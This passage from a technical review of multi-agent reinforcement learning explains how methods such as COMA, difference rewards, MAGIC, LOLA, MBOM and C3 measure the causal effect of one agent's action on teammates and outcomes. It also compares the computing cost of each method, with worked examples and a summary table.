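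Kazemi and colleagues either remove actions that lead to states where the record no longer affects the simulation, or require only that it have an effect at least once every few steps. Stricter limits keep the answer closer to the recorded case but can rule out better alternatives. In tests on a grid world and on models of an epidemic and of sepsis treatment, they often found a sequence of actions that met the limits and was optimal or nearly so.

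### Effects that pass through a teammate's decisions

MAGIC's score counts a push as influence even if the pushed robot makes the same decisions afterwards. *MACIE* (2025) has the same limitation as a measure of influence on decisions. It replaces one agent's actions throughout a run, uses a learned causal model to simulate the other agents' responses, and compares the outcomes. The difference includes every way the agent affects the result, not only its effects through other agents' decisions.

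The agent-specific effect of Triantafyllou and colleagues counts only what passes through chosen agents' later actions. To measure the effect of a signal through B, one needs to imagine three worlds:

1. A signals. Record everything B does from then on.
2. A stays silent, as it really did. Record what everyone else does.
3. A stays silent, but B is made to repeat its actions from the first world. Everyone else repeats their actions from the second.

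If $a$ is the signal and $a^*$ is silence, the effect on an outcome $y$ is

$$P\big(y\mid do(a^*),\ \text{B acts as under } a,\ \text{others act as under } a^*\big)-P\big(y\mid do(a^*)\big).$$

If the signal would have made B drive over and push the crate, B also does this in the third world, and the crate moves. The whole effect then passes through B. With the push, B takes the same actions in every world, so the third world is the same as the second and the effect through B is zero.

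B's responses to physical changes still count as decisions. In the sepsis example, a clinician may ignore the AI's suggestions but take over when the patient gets worse. A different suggestion could change what the clinician does later by changing the patient's condition. The agent-specific effect includes this influence, while some older measures exclude it. Another measure holds the AI's later actions fixed but lets its alternative treatment reach the patient. This measure can attribute an effect to the clinician even if the clinician never overrides the AI.

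The third world creates a problem because B's actions come from a world in which the signal changed the next state, while the outcome comes from a world in which it did not. Calculating the effect requires knowing how the same random events would have played out in both. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be identified, even with experiments, when the outcome is more than one step after the action. This is true of the average effect as well as the effect on one occasion. The effect becomes identifiable under the assumptions of noise monotonicity and independent noise for each variable.

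The algorithm starts from a recorded run and draws random numbers that would have produced it. It simulates the alternative action with those numbers to see what the chosen agents would do. It then simulates the original action with the same numbers, but forces the chosen agents to act as they did in the first simulation and all other agents to repeat their recorded actions. The estimate is the share of these second simulations that end in the outcome $y$, minus 1 if the real run also ended in $y$. It is unbiased if the assumptions hold.

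The researchers tested the method's accuracy in a game where six agents move through a small network and try to spread evenly over three exits. They knew the true causal model, so they could compute the correct effects for 854 alternative actions in failed runs. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies had little effect on accuracy. Assuming the wrong order of actions could cause large errors, but exactly reversing the correct order caused only small ones, as expected, because reversing the line does not change which stretches overlap.

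The sepsis simulator experiment covered 9,197 alternative actions that would probably have saved a patient. The more the clinician trusted the AI, the less effect the AI's actions had through the clinician, and they had none when the clinician never intervened. Even when trust was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), nearly 40% of the AI's actions with a large total effect worked mostly through the clinician's response. The true causal model is unknown, but the pattern was similar under five other randomly chosen sets of orders. This is better evidence for the overall trend than for any one patient's figure, because errors for individual actions can cancel out in an average.

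### Dividing up the total effect

In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the total effect of an action between the agents' responses and changes in the environment. Let $Y$ be the recorded outcome, $Y_a$ the outcome had the agent taken the alternative action, and $Y_m$ the outcome in a mixed world, where the agent takes its original action but everyone's later actions are those that would have followed the alternative. Then

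$$\mathbb E[Y_a]-Y=\big(\mathbb E[Y_m]-Y\big)+\big(\mathbb E[Y_a]-\mathbb E[Y_m]\big).$$

The first bracket is the effect through the agents, including later actions by the agent that made the original choice, and the second is the effect through the environment. In the earlier sepsis case, they are 0.374 and 0.446.

The division of the effect between B's response and the environment depends on which one changes first. Suppose a crate has a brake, and B comes to push it if A releases the brake. In the recorded run, A left the brake on, B stayed away and the crate did not move. If A had released the brake, B would have pushed the crate and it would have moved. Making B push with the brake on does not move the crate, so the formula assigns none of the effect to B's response and all of it to the environment. Releasing the brake while keeping B away does not move the crate either, so changing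 the environment first would assign the whole effect to B's response. The formula's two parts always add up to the total effect, but it assigns any effect that needs both changes to the environment.

Dividing the agents' share among individuals raises the same difficulty. Over 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator, the separate effects through the clinician and the AI had a sum that was wrong by as much as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which adds the agents in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. For the single patient, this assigns about 26% of the total effect to the AI's later responses. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen those responses should bear only the remaining 74% of the blame.

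In one test with a language model, a planner told two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The method attributed all of the effect that passed through the agents to the robot and none to the planner. This happened because the planner can affect the world only through the robots' actions, which the method fixes separately when it calculates the planner's share. An agent that only communicates can therefore receive a share of zero even when its messages influenced its teammates.

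## What simulation costs compared with model-free learning

Even when its causal assumptions are sound, simulation is worthwhile only if it improves on model-free learning enough to justify the resources it uses.

Learning places several demands on a team. Interacting with the real environment takes time and wears out equipment. Computation during training uses processor time before deployment, while computation during play delays every decision. An agent that trains separately from its teammates may have to query them to find out how they would act. For language models, the main demand is generating text, which developers measure in tokens.

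How much computation is worth using to avoid a real interaction depends on the task. If a warehouse robot needs ten seconds to push a crate, a million simulated pushes may take less time than one real push. In a fast computer game, a real step takes so little time that a slow simulation of it would be pointless. Most methods reduce one demand but increase another. AORPO, for example, needs fewer real interactions but has to train and run several models. The search methods for Hanabi need no extra training but take hours of processor time per game. MAGIC adds computation during training but none during play, because the trained agents no longer use its simulations.

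### Scoring alternatives without simulating a response

The cheapest way to ask "what if this agent had acted differently?" leaves the teammates out of the question. Difference rewards, an older idea that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, build on, compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c^i$:

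$$D^i=r(s,\mathbf a)-r\big(s,(c^i,\mathbf a^{-i})\big).$$

Here $\mathbf a^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actual actions. Suppose A and B push the crate together and earn 1 point while a third robot stacks shelves. If the default action is to stand still, A and B each get a difference reward of 1 and the third robot gets 0. With the team's reward alone, all three would get the same credit. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so any action that raises $D^i$ also raises the team's reward.

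Difference rewards usually require a simulator that can replay each step separately for each agent. With five agents, 1,024 recorded steps require 5,120 extra simulated steps. The designer also has to choose a default action to substitute for the agent's own, which is often difficult. A learned predictor of rewards can replace the simulator, but it still needs a default action.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) remove both requirements. COMA trains a central critic $Q$ to predict the team's return from the state and everyone's actions. It then gives agent $i$ the advantage

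$$A^i(s,\mathbf a)=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{\tilde a^i}\pi^i(\tilde a^i\mid\tau^i)\,Q\big(s,(\tilde a^i,\mathbf a^{-i})\big),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the agent's history and the sum runs over all the actions it could have taken. The agent's usual behaviour takes the place of the default action. Subtracting this average leaves the expected policy update unchanged, because the average does not depend on which action the agent took. The agent-specific gate that Yu and colleagues tried in MAGIC makes almost the same comparison, but weights 64 randomly drawn actions equally.

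The design of COMA's critic reduces the computation needed for the sum. The network takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s actions. With five agents and 12 actions each, it needs 12 outputs, whereas a critic with one output for every combination of actions would need 12<sup>5</sup> = 248,832. One pass scores all of an agent's alternatives, so five agents need five passes, which a processor can run together. In StarCraft battles, Foerster and colleagues found that COMA performed significantly better on average than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods they tested.

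This shortcut depends on a short list of actions. For continuous actions, the algorithm must either sample alternatives or restrict the policy and critic to a mathematical form that makes the average easy to calculate. For a language-model agent, an action is a whole message, and no network can have a separate output for each possible message.

### What happens to the teammate's response

Holding B's action fixed is reasonable when the agents act simultaneously, because B cannot react to A's signal until the next step. COMA's comparison includes B's later reaction only through the return that the critic predicts. In the first warehouse example, the critic would correctly value a signal at 0.7 and silence at 0.3.

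The critic does not show where the 0.4 difference comes from. It would predict the same values if B ignored the signal and an automatic conveyor moved the crate. This may not matter for training a policy, but it matters to a designer who wants to reward influence on teammates or find out whether a teammate responds to signals. The critic's predictions can also become outdated when B changes. If B's training lowers its probability of coming after a signal from 0.8 to 0.5, the value of signalling falls to 0.4, but the critic will keep predicting 0.7 until it has trained on enough new experience. A simulation that runs B's current network includes the change immediately.

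Holding B's action fixed causes a much larger error if A moves first and B replies within the same step, as in the basic version of the influence reward. Suppose A signals and B comes. With B's action fixed at "come", the team earns 0.9 with the signal and 1 without it, because signalling reduces the reward by 0.1. If A signals half the time, the signal's advantage is −0.05. If B stays away, the values are −0.1 and 0, which give the same advantage. Signalling raises the team's expected reward from 0.3 to 0.7 by changing B's reply, but the calculation always penalises the signal because it holds that reply fixed.

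Difference rewards have a milder form of this problem even when the agents move simultaneously. If silence is the default action, A's difference reward for signalling is −0.1, because B has not yet had time to come. A gets a difference reward of 1 later, when it pushes the crate with B. So A can still learn to signal, but it has to connect the signal with the later reward by trial and error.

The one-step influence reward includes teammates' responses and requires a moderate amount of computation. For 1,024 steps, five source agents, four teammates per source agent and 12 actions, the algorithm runs a policy network 245,760 times.

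### Counting MAGIC's simulated steps

MAGIC's simulation grows with four quantities: the number of recorded steps in a batch $B$, the number of agents $N$, the number of alternative actions $K$ and the horizon $H$. The number of forward-model steps is on the order of

$$B\times N\times K\times H.$$

In the particle games, a batch of 1,024 transitions with five agents, 64 alternatives and three steps requires 1,024 × 5 × 64 × 3 = 983,040 counterfactual steps. The branches that keep the real action add slightly more. Difference rewards would need 1/192 as many simulated steps for the same batch.

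The formula leaves out the teammates' decisions. After the first step, every agent must choose an action in every branch. With 327,680 branches, two further steps and five agents, that adds about 3.3 million runs of policy networks. The number of policy runs grows with the square of the team's size, because a larger team has more source agents and more agents responding in each branch. Doubling the team to ten would double the number of forward-model steps but quadruple the policy runs to 13.1 million.

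Yu and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce computation for very large teams, neither of which they used in their main experiments. The algorithm could compute scores for only some of the source agents in each batch, or measure effects only on nearby teammates. Simulating fewer alternatives would also reduce computation. In Predator Prey, the return was 55.8 with 16 alternatives, 57.1 with 32 and 57.6 with 64, so halving the number from 64 to 32 barely lowered the return.

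In StarCraft, some of the 64 branches must repeat the same action. On the corridor map, a unit faces 24 enemies and has at most about 30 actions. Repeated branches still average out some of the randomness in later actions, but trying each alternative once would take fewer than half as many branches.

### Why a million steps add so little time

Yu and colleagues compared training times on one RTX 3090 graphics card. MAGIC took about 10% longer to train than SCIC, the one-step method. SCIC took about 15% longer than MADDPG in the particle games and 25% longer than MAPPO in StarCraft. Multiplying these rounded figures gives MAGIC an overhead of roughly 27% over MADDPG and 38% over MAPPO.

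A single training run with MAGIC took 3.9 hours in the particle games and 11.4 hours in StarCraft. Based on the same percentages, the runs would have taken about 3.1 and 8.3 hours without it. The main StarCraft results required five runs on each of six maps, or about 340 hours for MAGIC alone.

The StarCraft figures help explain why so many simulated steps add so little time. Training runs for 10 million environment steps, split into 3,125 cycles of 3,200 steps. On a map with five agents, each cycle needs about 3.1 million forward-model steps. The extra 3.1 hours of training come to 3.6 seconds per cycle, or roughly one microsecond per simulated step, including the time to train the forward model. MAPPO itself takes about 9.5 seconds per cycle, or 3 milliseconds per real step. An ordinary training step therefore takes about 2,500 times as long as a simulated step.

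Simulation takes little computing time partly because the forward model is small and mostly performs a few matrix multiplications. A graphics card can process thousands of branches at once, and only the three steps within a branch must run in sequence. An ordinary training step includes running the game and updating the policy and critic, which takes far longer than a small network's prediction.

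The low overhead may not carry over to other problems. A robot that learns from camera images needs a much larger forward model, and the same 983,040 steps could then take most of the training time. Longer horizons add sequential work that more processors cannot speed up. For MAGIC, a short horizon is already better for accuracy, and it also takes less computation.

### Whether model-free learning could use the time better

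The experiments with MAGIC gave every method the same number of environment steps, so MAGIC, which takes longer per step, had more computing time than the other methods. Each step takes 1.265 times as long as with MADDPG, so MAGIC reaches a given result sooner only if it needs fewer than 1/1.265 = 79% as many steps. Against MAPPO, the threshold is 73%.

In the published averages for Predator Prey, MADDPG's return peaked at 35.7 and finished at 34.1, so it had probably stopped improving. MAGIC's return averaged 48.1 over the whole of training and peaked at 62.1. It can't have been below 35.7 for more than about 53% of training, or its average would have been lower. Even with its overhead, MAGIC therefore passed MADDPG's best return within about two-thirds of the time that MADDPG's full run took.

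The same argument fails in StarCraft. MAGIC's win rate averaged 63.4% over training, below MAPPO's final 73.3%, so these figures do not show how early MAGIC moved ahead. Training MAPPO for 37.5% longer might close part of the gap. Surio and colleagues ran a similar check on single language-model agents by doubling the number of runs for the method that used less compute, which closed only a small part of the gap.

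### Paying in queries and extra critics

AORPO, which Zhang and colleagues designed for agents that train separately, also has to pay for queries to teammates.

A rollout of $k$ steps would need one query per teammate per step if the agent had no models of its teammates. With a model of teammate $j$ for the first $n^j$ steps, the number of queries falls to

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(k-n^j).$$

In the earlier example, with a ten-step rollout and models that replace three teammates for 10, 5 and 2 steps, the agent sends 0 + 5 + 8 = 13 queries instead of 30. But sending fewer queries requires more computation. Each agent trains a model of every other agent and a set of several forward models, from which it picks one at random for each prediction. A team of four would train 12 models of teammates and four sets of forward models. The extra computation makes sense when communication or real interaction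 takes a lot of time or resources, but would be wasteful when all the agents run on the same computer.

Fayad and Ibrahim's method has to train its copies of the teammates' critics, though a copy takes less training than a new critic. Normally only one agent tries to influence its teammates, but in a symmetric version every agent does. On a StarCraft map with five units, the symmetric version learned faster and won significantly more often, but it doubled the computation, which the researchers say restricts its use in larger settings.

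The doubling is unlikely to hold for every team size. One source agent in a team of $N$ needs $N-1$ copied critics, and making all $N$ agents sources raises this to $N(N-1)$, which in a team of five is an increase from 4 to 20. Total computation can still only double if the copies account for a small part of the original computation, but their share would grow with the team.

### The cost of simulating learning

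Predicting how a teammate will learn takes more computation than predicting how it will act. LOLA's extra term involves a second derivative for every pair made of one parameter from each agent. For two networks with 10,000 parameters each, the full table would have 100 million entries.

A program can avoid building that table by first taking the dot product of agent 2's gradient and the vector $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, with the vector held constant. Differentiating the resulting number with respect to agent 1's parameters gives the whole extra term. Computation then grows roughly in proportion to network size, as it does for an ordinary gradient, though each update takes more time and memory.

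The amount of experience LOLA needs to estimate these derivatives may be a larger drawback. In the shared-reward Coin Game, PPO, a model-free method, quickly learned to cooperate, but LOLA-DiCE had not done so after 200 iterations. Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to LOLA-DiCE estimating the other agent's gradients inefficiently, though the result comes from only one game.

MBOM does much of its simulation during play. The computation grows linearly with the number of reasoning levels but exponentially with the length of the rollouts. If the other agent has five actions, there are 5<sup>2</sup> = 25 possible sequences for its current action and the next one, and 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 for its current action and the next five.

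Adding agents has a similar effect, because MBOM treats them as one agent with a joint action. Three predators with five actions each have 125 joint actions, so two steps allow 125<sup>2</sup> = 15,625 sequences. MBOM limits the computation by sampling sequences instead of trying them all, but a fixed-size sample covers a smaller share as the number of sequences grows. Yu, Jiang and colleagues used five further actions and three levels in the football game, but only one further action and two levels against the three predators. They report these growth rates but no running times.

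Producing MBOM's varied training partners adds to the computation it needs. The 200 partners came from ten PPO runs, with 20 policies saved from each. The other methods in the comparison had the same training partners, but an ordinary PPO agent could have learned without them.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping uses real interactions instead of simulated ones. If a partner needs 100 updates to learn, and the shaper must observe 1,000 of these learning runs to discover what works, the partner has to make 100,000 updates. ShapeLLM keeps this manageable with five-episode trials, but they miss any influence that takes longer to appear.

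### When re-running takes less text

Simulation does not always require more computation. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, C3 generated less text than the model-free methods because each re-run reuses the text before the point of change. To get eight final answers per problem, MAPPO and MAGRPO generated eight plans and eight answers, or 16 messages. C3 generated two plans and four answers for each plan, or 10 messages.

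With messages of up to 2,048 tokens, training took 120.0 million tokens with C3, 37% fewer than the 191.9 million with MAPPO. The agents worked through 5,000 problems twice, so C3 used 12,000 tokens per problem each time and MAPPO about 19,200. Messages averaged roughly 1,200 tokens with both methods, so the difference comes from C3's agents writing fewer messages.

MAGRPO used 213.6 million tokens, but this comparison overstates C3's advantage because MAGRPO's training collapsed and its messages then grew to the maximum length. For the three-agent team, with a limit of 512 tokens per message, C3 used 418.4 million tokens, MAPPO 616.1 million and MAGRPO 703.1 million. C3 also scored highest on MATH500 and on the average of three benchmarks.

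These comparisons gave each method the same number of final answers, but not of tokens. C3's simulation was at a disadvantage because it used less text, yet C3 still did better. The token counts also leave out the computation for MAPPO's critic, a separate language model that C3 does not need.

C3's saving depends on sharing the same answers between two purposes, comparing the plans and comparing the answers to each plan. Separate re-runs for every message would be far more expensive in a long chain. With $n$ alternatives for each of $K$ messages and $c$ continuations per alternative, the team would have to write

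$$nK+nc\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

messages in addition to the original run. The first term counts the alternatives and the second the messages that follow them. With four alternatives and four continuations, a two-agent chain needs 24 messages and a ten-agent chain 760. A fixed total budget avoids this growth, at the price of fewer alternatives per message.

### Costs of the main methods

The figures below include both measurements and the worked examples above, so they show what kind of resources each method uses but do not rank the methods. The last column lists what a team gives up by choosing a method that uses fewer resources.

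| Method | What it simulates | How the cost grows | Measured or calculated cost | What a cheaper method loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | One step with a default action | One simulated step per agent and recorded step | 5,120 steps for 1,024 recorded steps and 5 agents | A shared reward does not separate the agents' contributions |
| COMA | No response; a critic scores the alternatives | One critic pass per agent and recorded step | 5,120 passes for the same batch | One shared advantage gives every agent the same credit |
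| Influence reward | Teammates' next actions | Source agents × teammates × actions | 245,760 policy runs for the same batch with 12 actions | COMA does not show the response separately |
| MAGIC | Everyone's behaviour over several steps | $B \times N \times K \times H$ model steps, with policy runs growing as $N^2$ | About 26.5% more time than MADDPG and 37.5% more than MAPPO; none in play | One-step methods miss delayed effects |
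| Influence function with copied critics | A few updates of each teammate's critic | $N-1$ copies for one source agent, $N(N-1)$ for all | About double when every agent is a source | An ordinary learner has no separate measure of its effect on teammates' values |
| AORPO | The environment and modelled teammates | Model steps grow with rollout length; queries depend on model errors | 13 queries per rollout instead of 30 in the example | Model-free learning needs more real interactions |
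| LOLA | One learning step of the other agent | Second derivatives, or third for the second-order version | No cooperation after 200 iterations of the shared-reward Coin Game | An ordinary learner ignores how its partner's policy will change |
| Model-Free Opponent Shaping | Nothing; it observes real learning | Partner updates per trial × number of trials | 5 partner episodes per shaper update in ShapeLLM | LOLA looks ahead only one learning step |
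| MBOM | Best responses at several levels of reasoning | Exponential in rollout length, linear in levels, steep in the number of agents | 15,625 possible sequences for 5 actions and 5 further steps | A model of past behaviour lags behind a partner that learns |
| C3 | Nothing; it re-runs the real agents | Alternatives, continuations and the number of later messages | 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO | A trained critic ranks messages less accurately |
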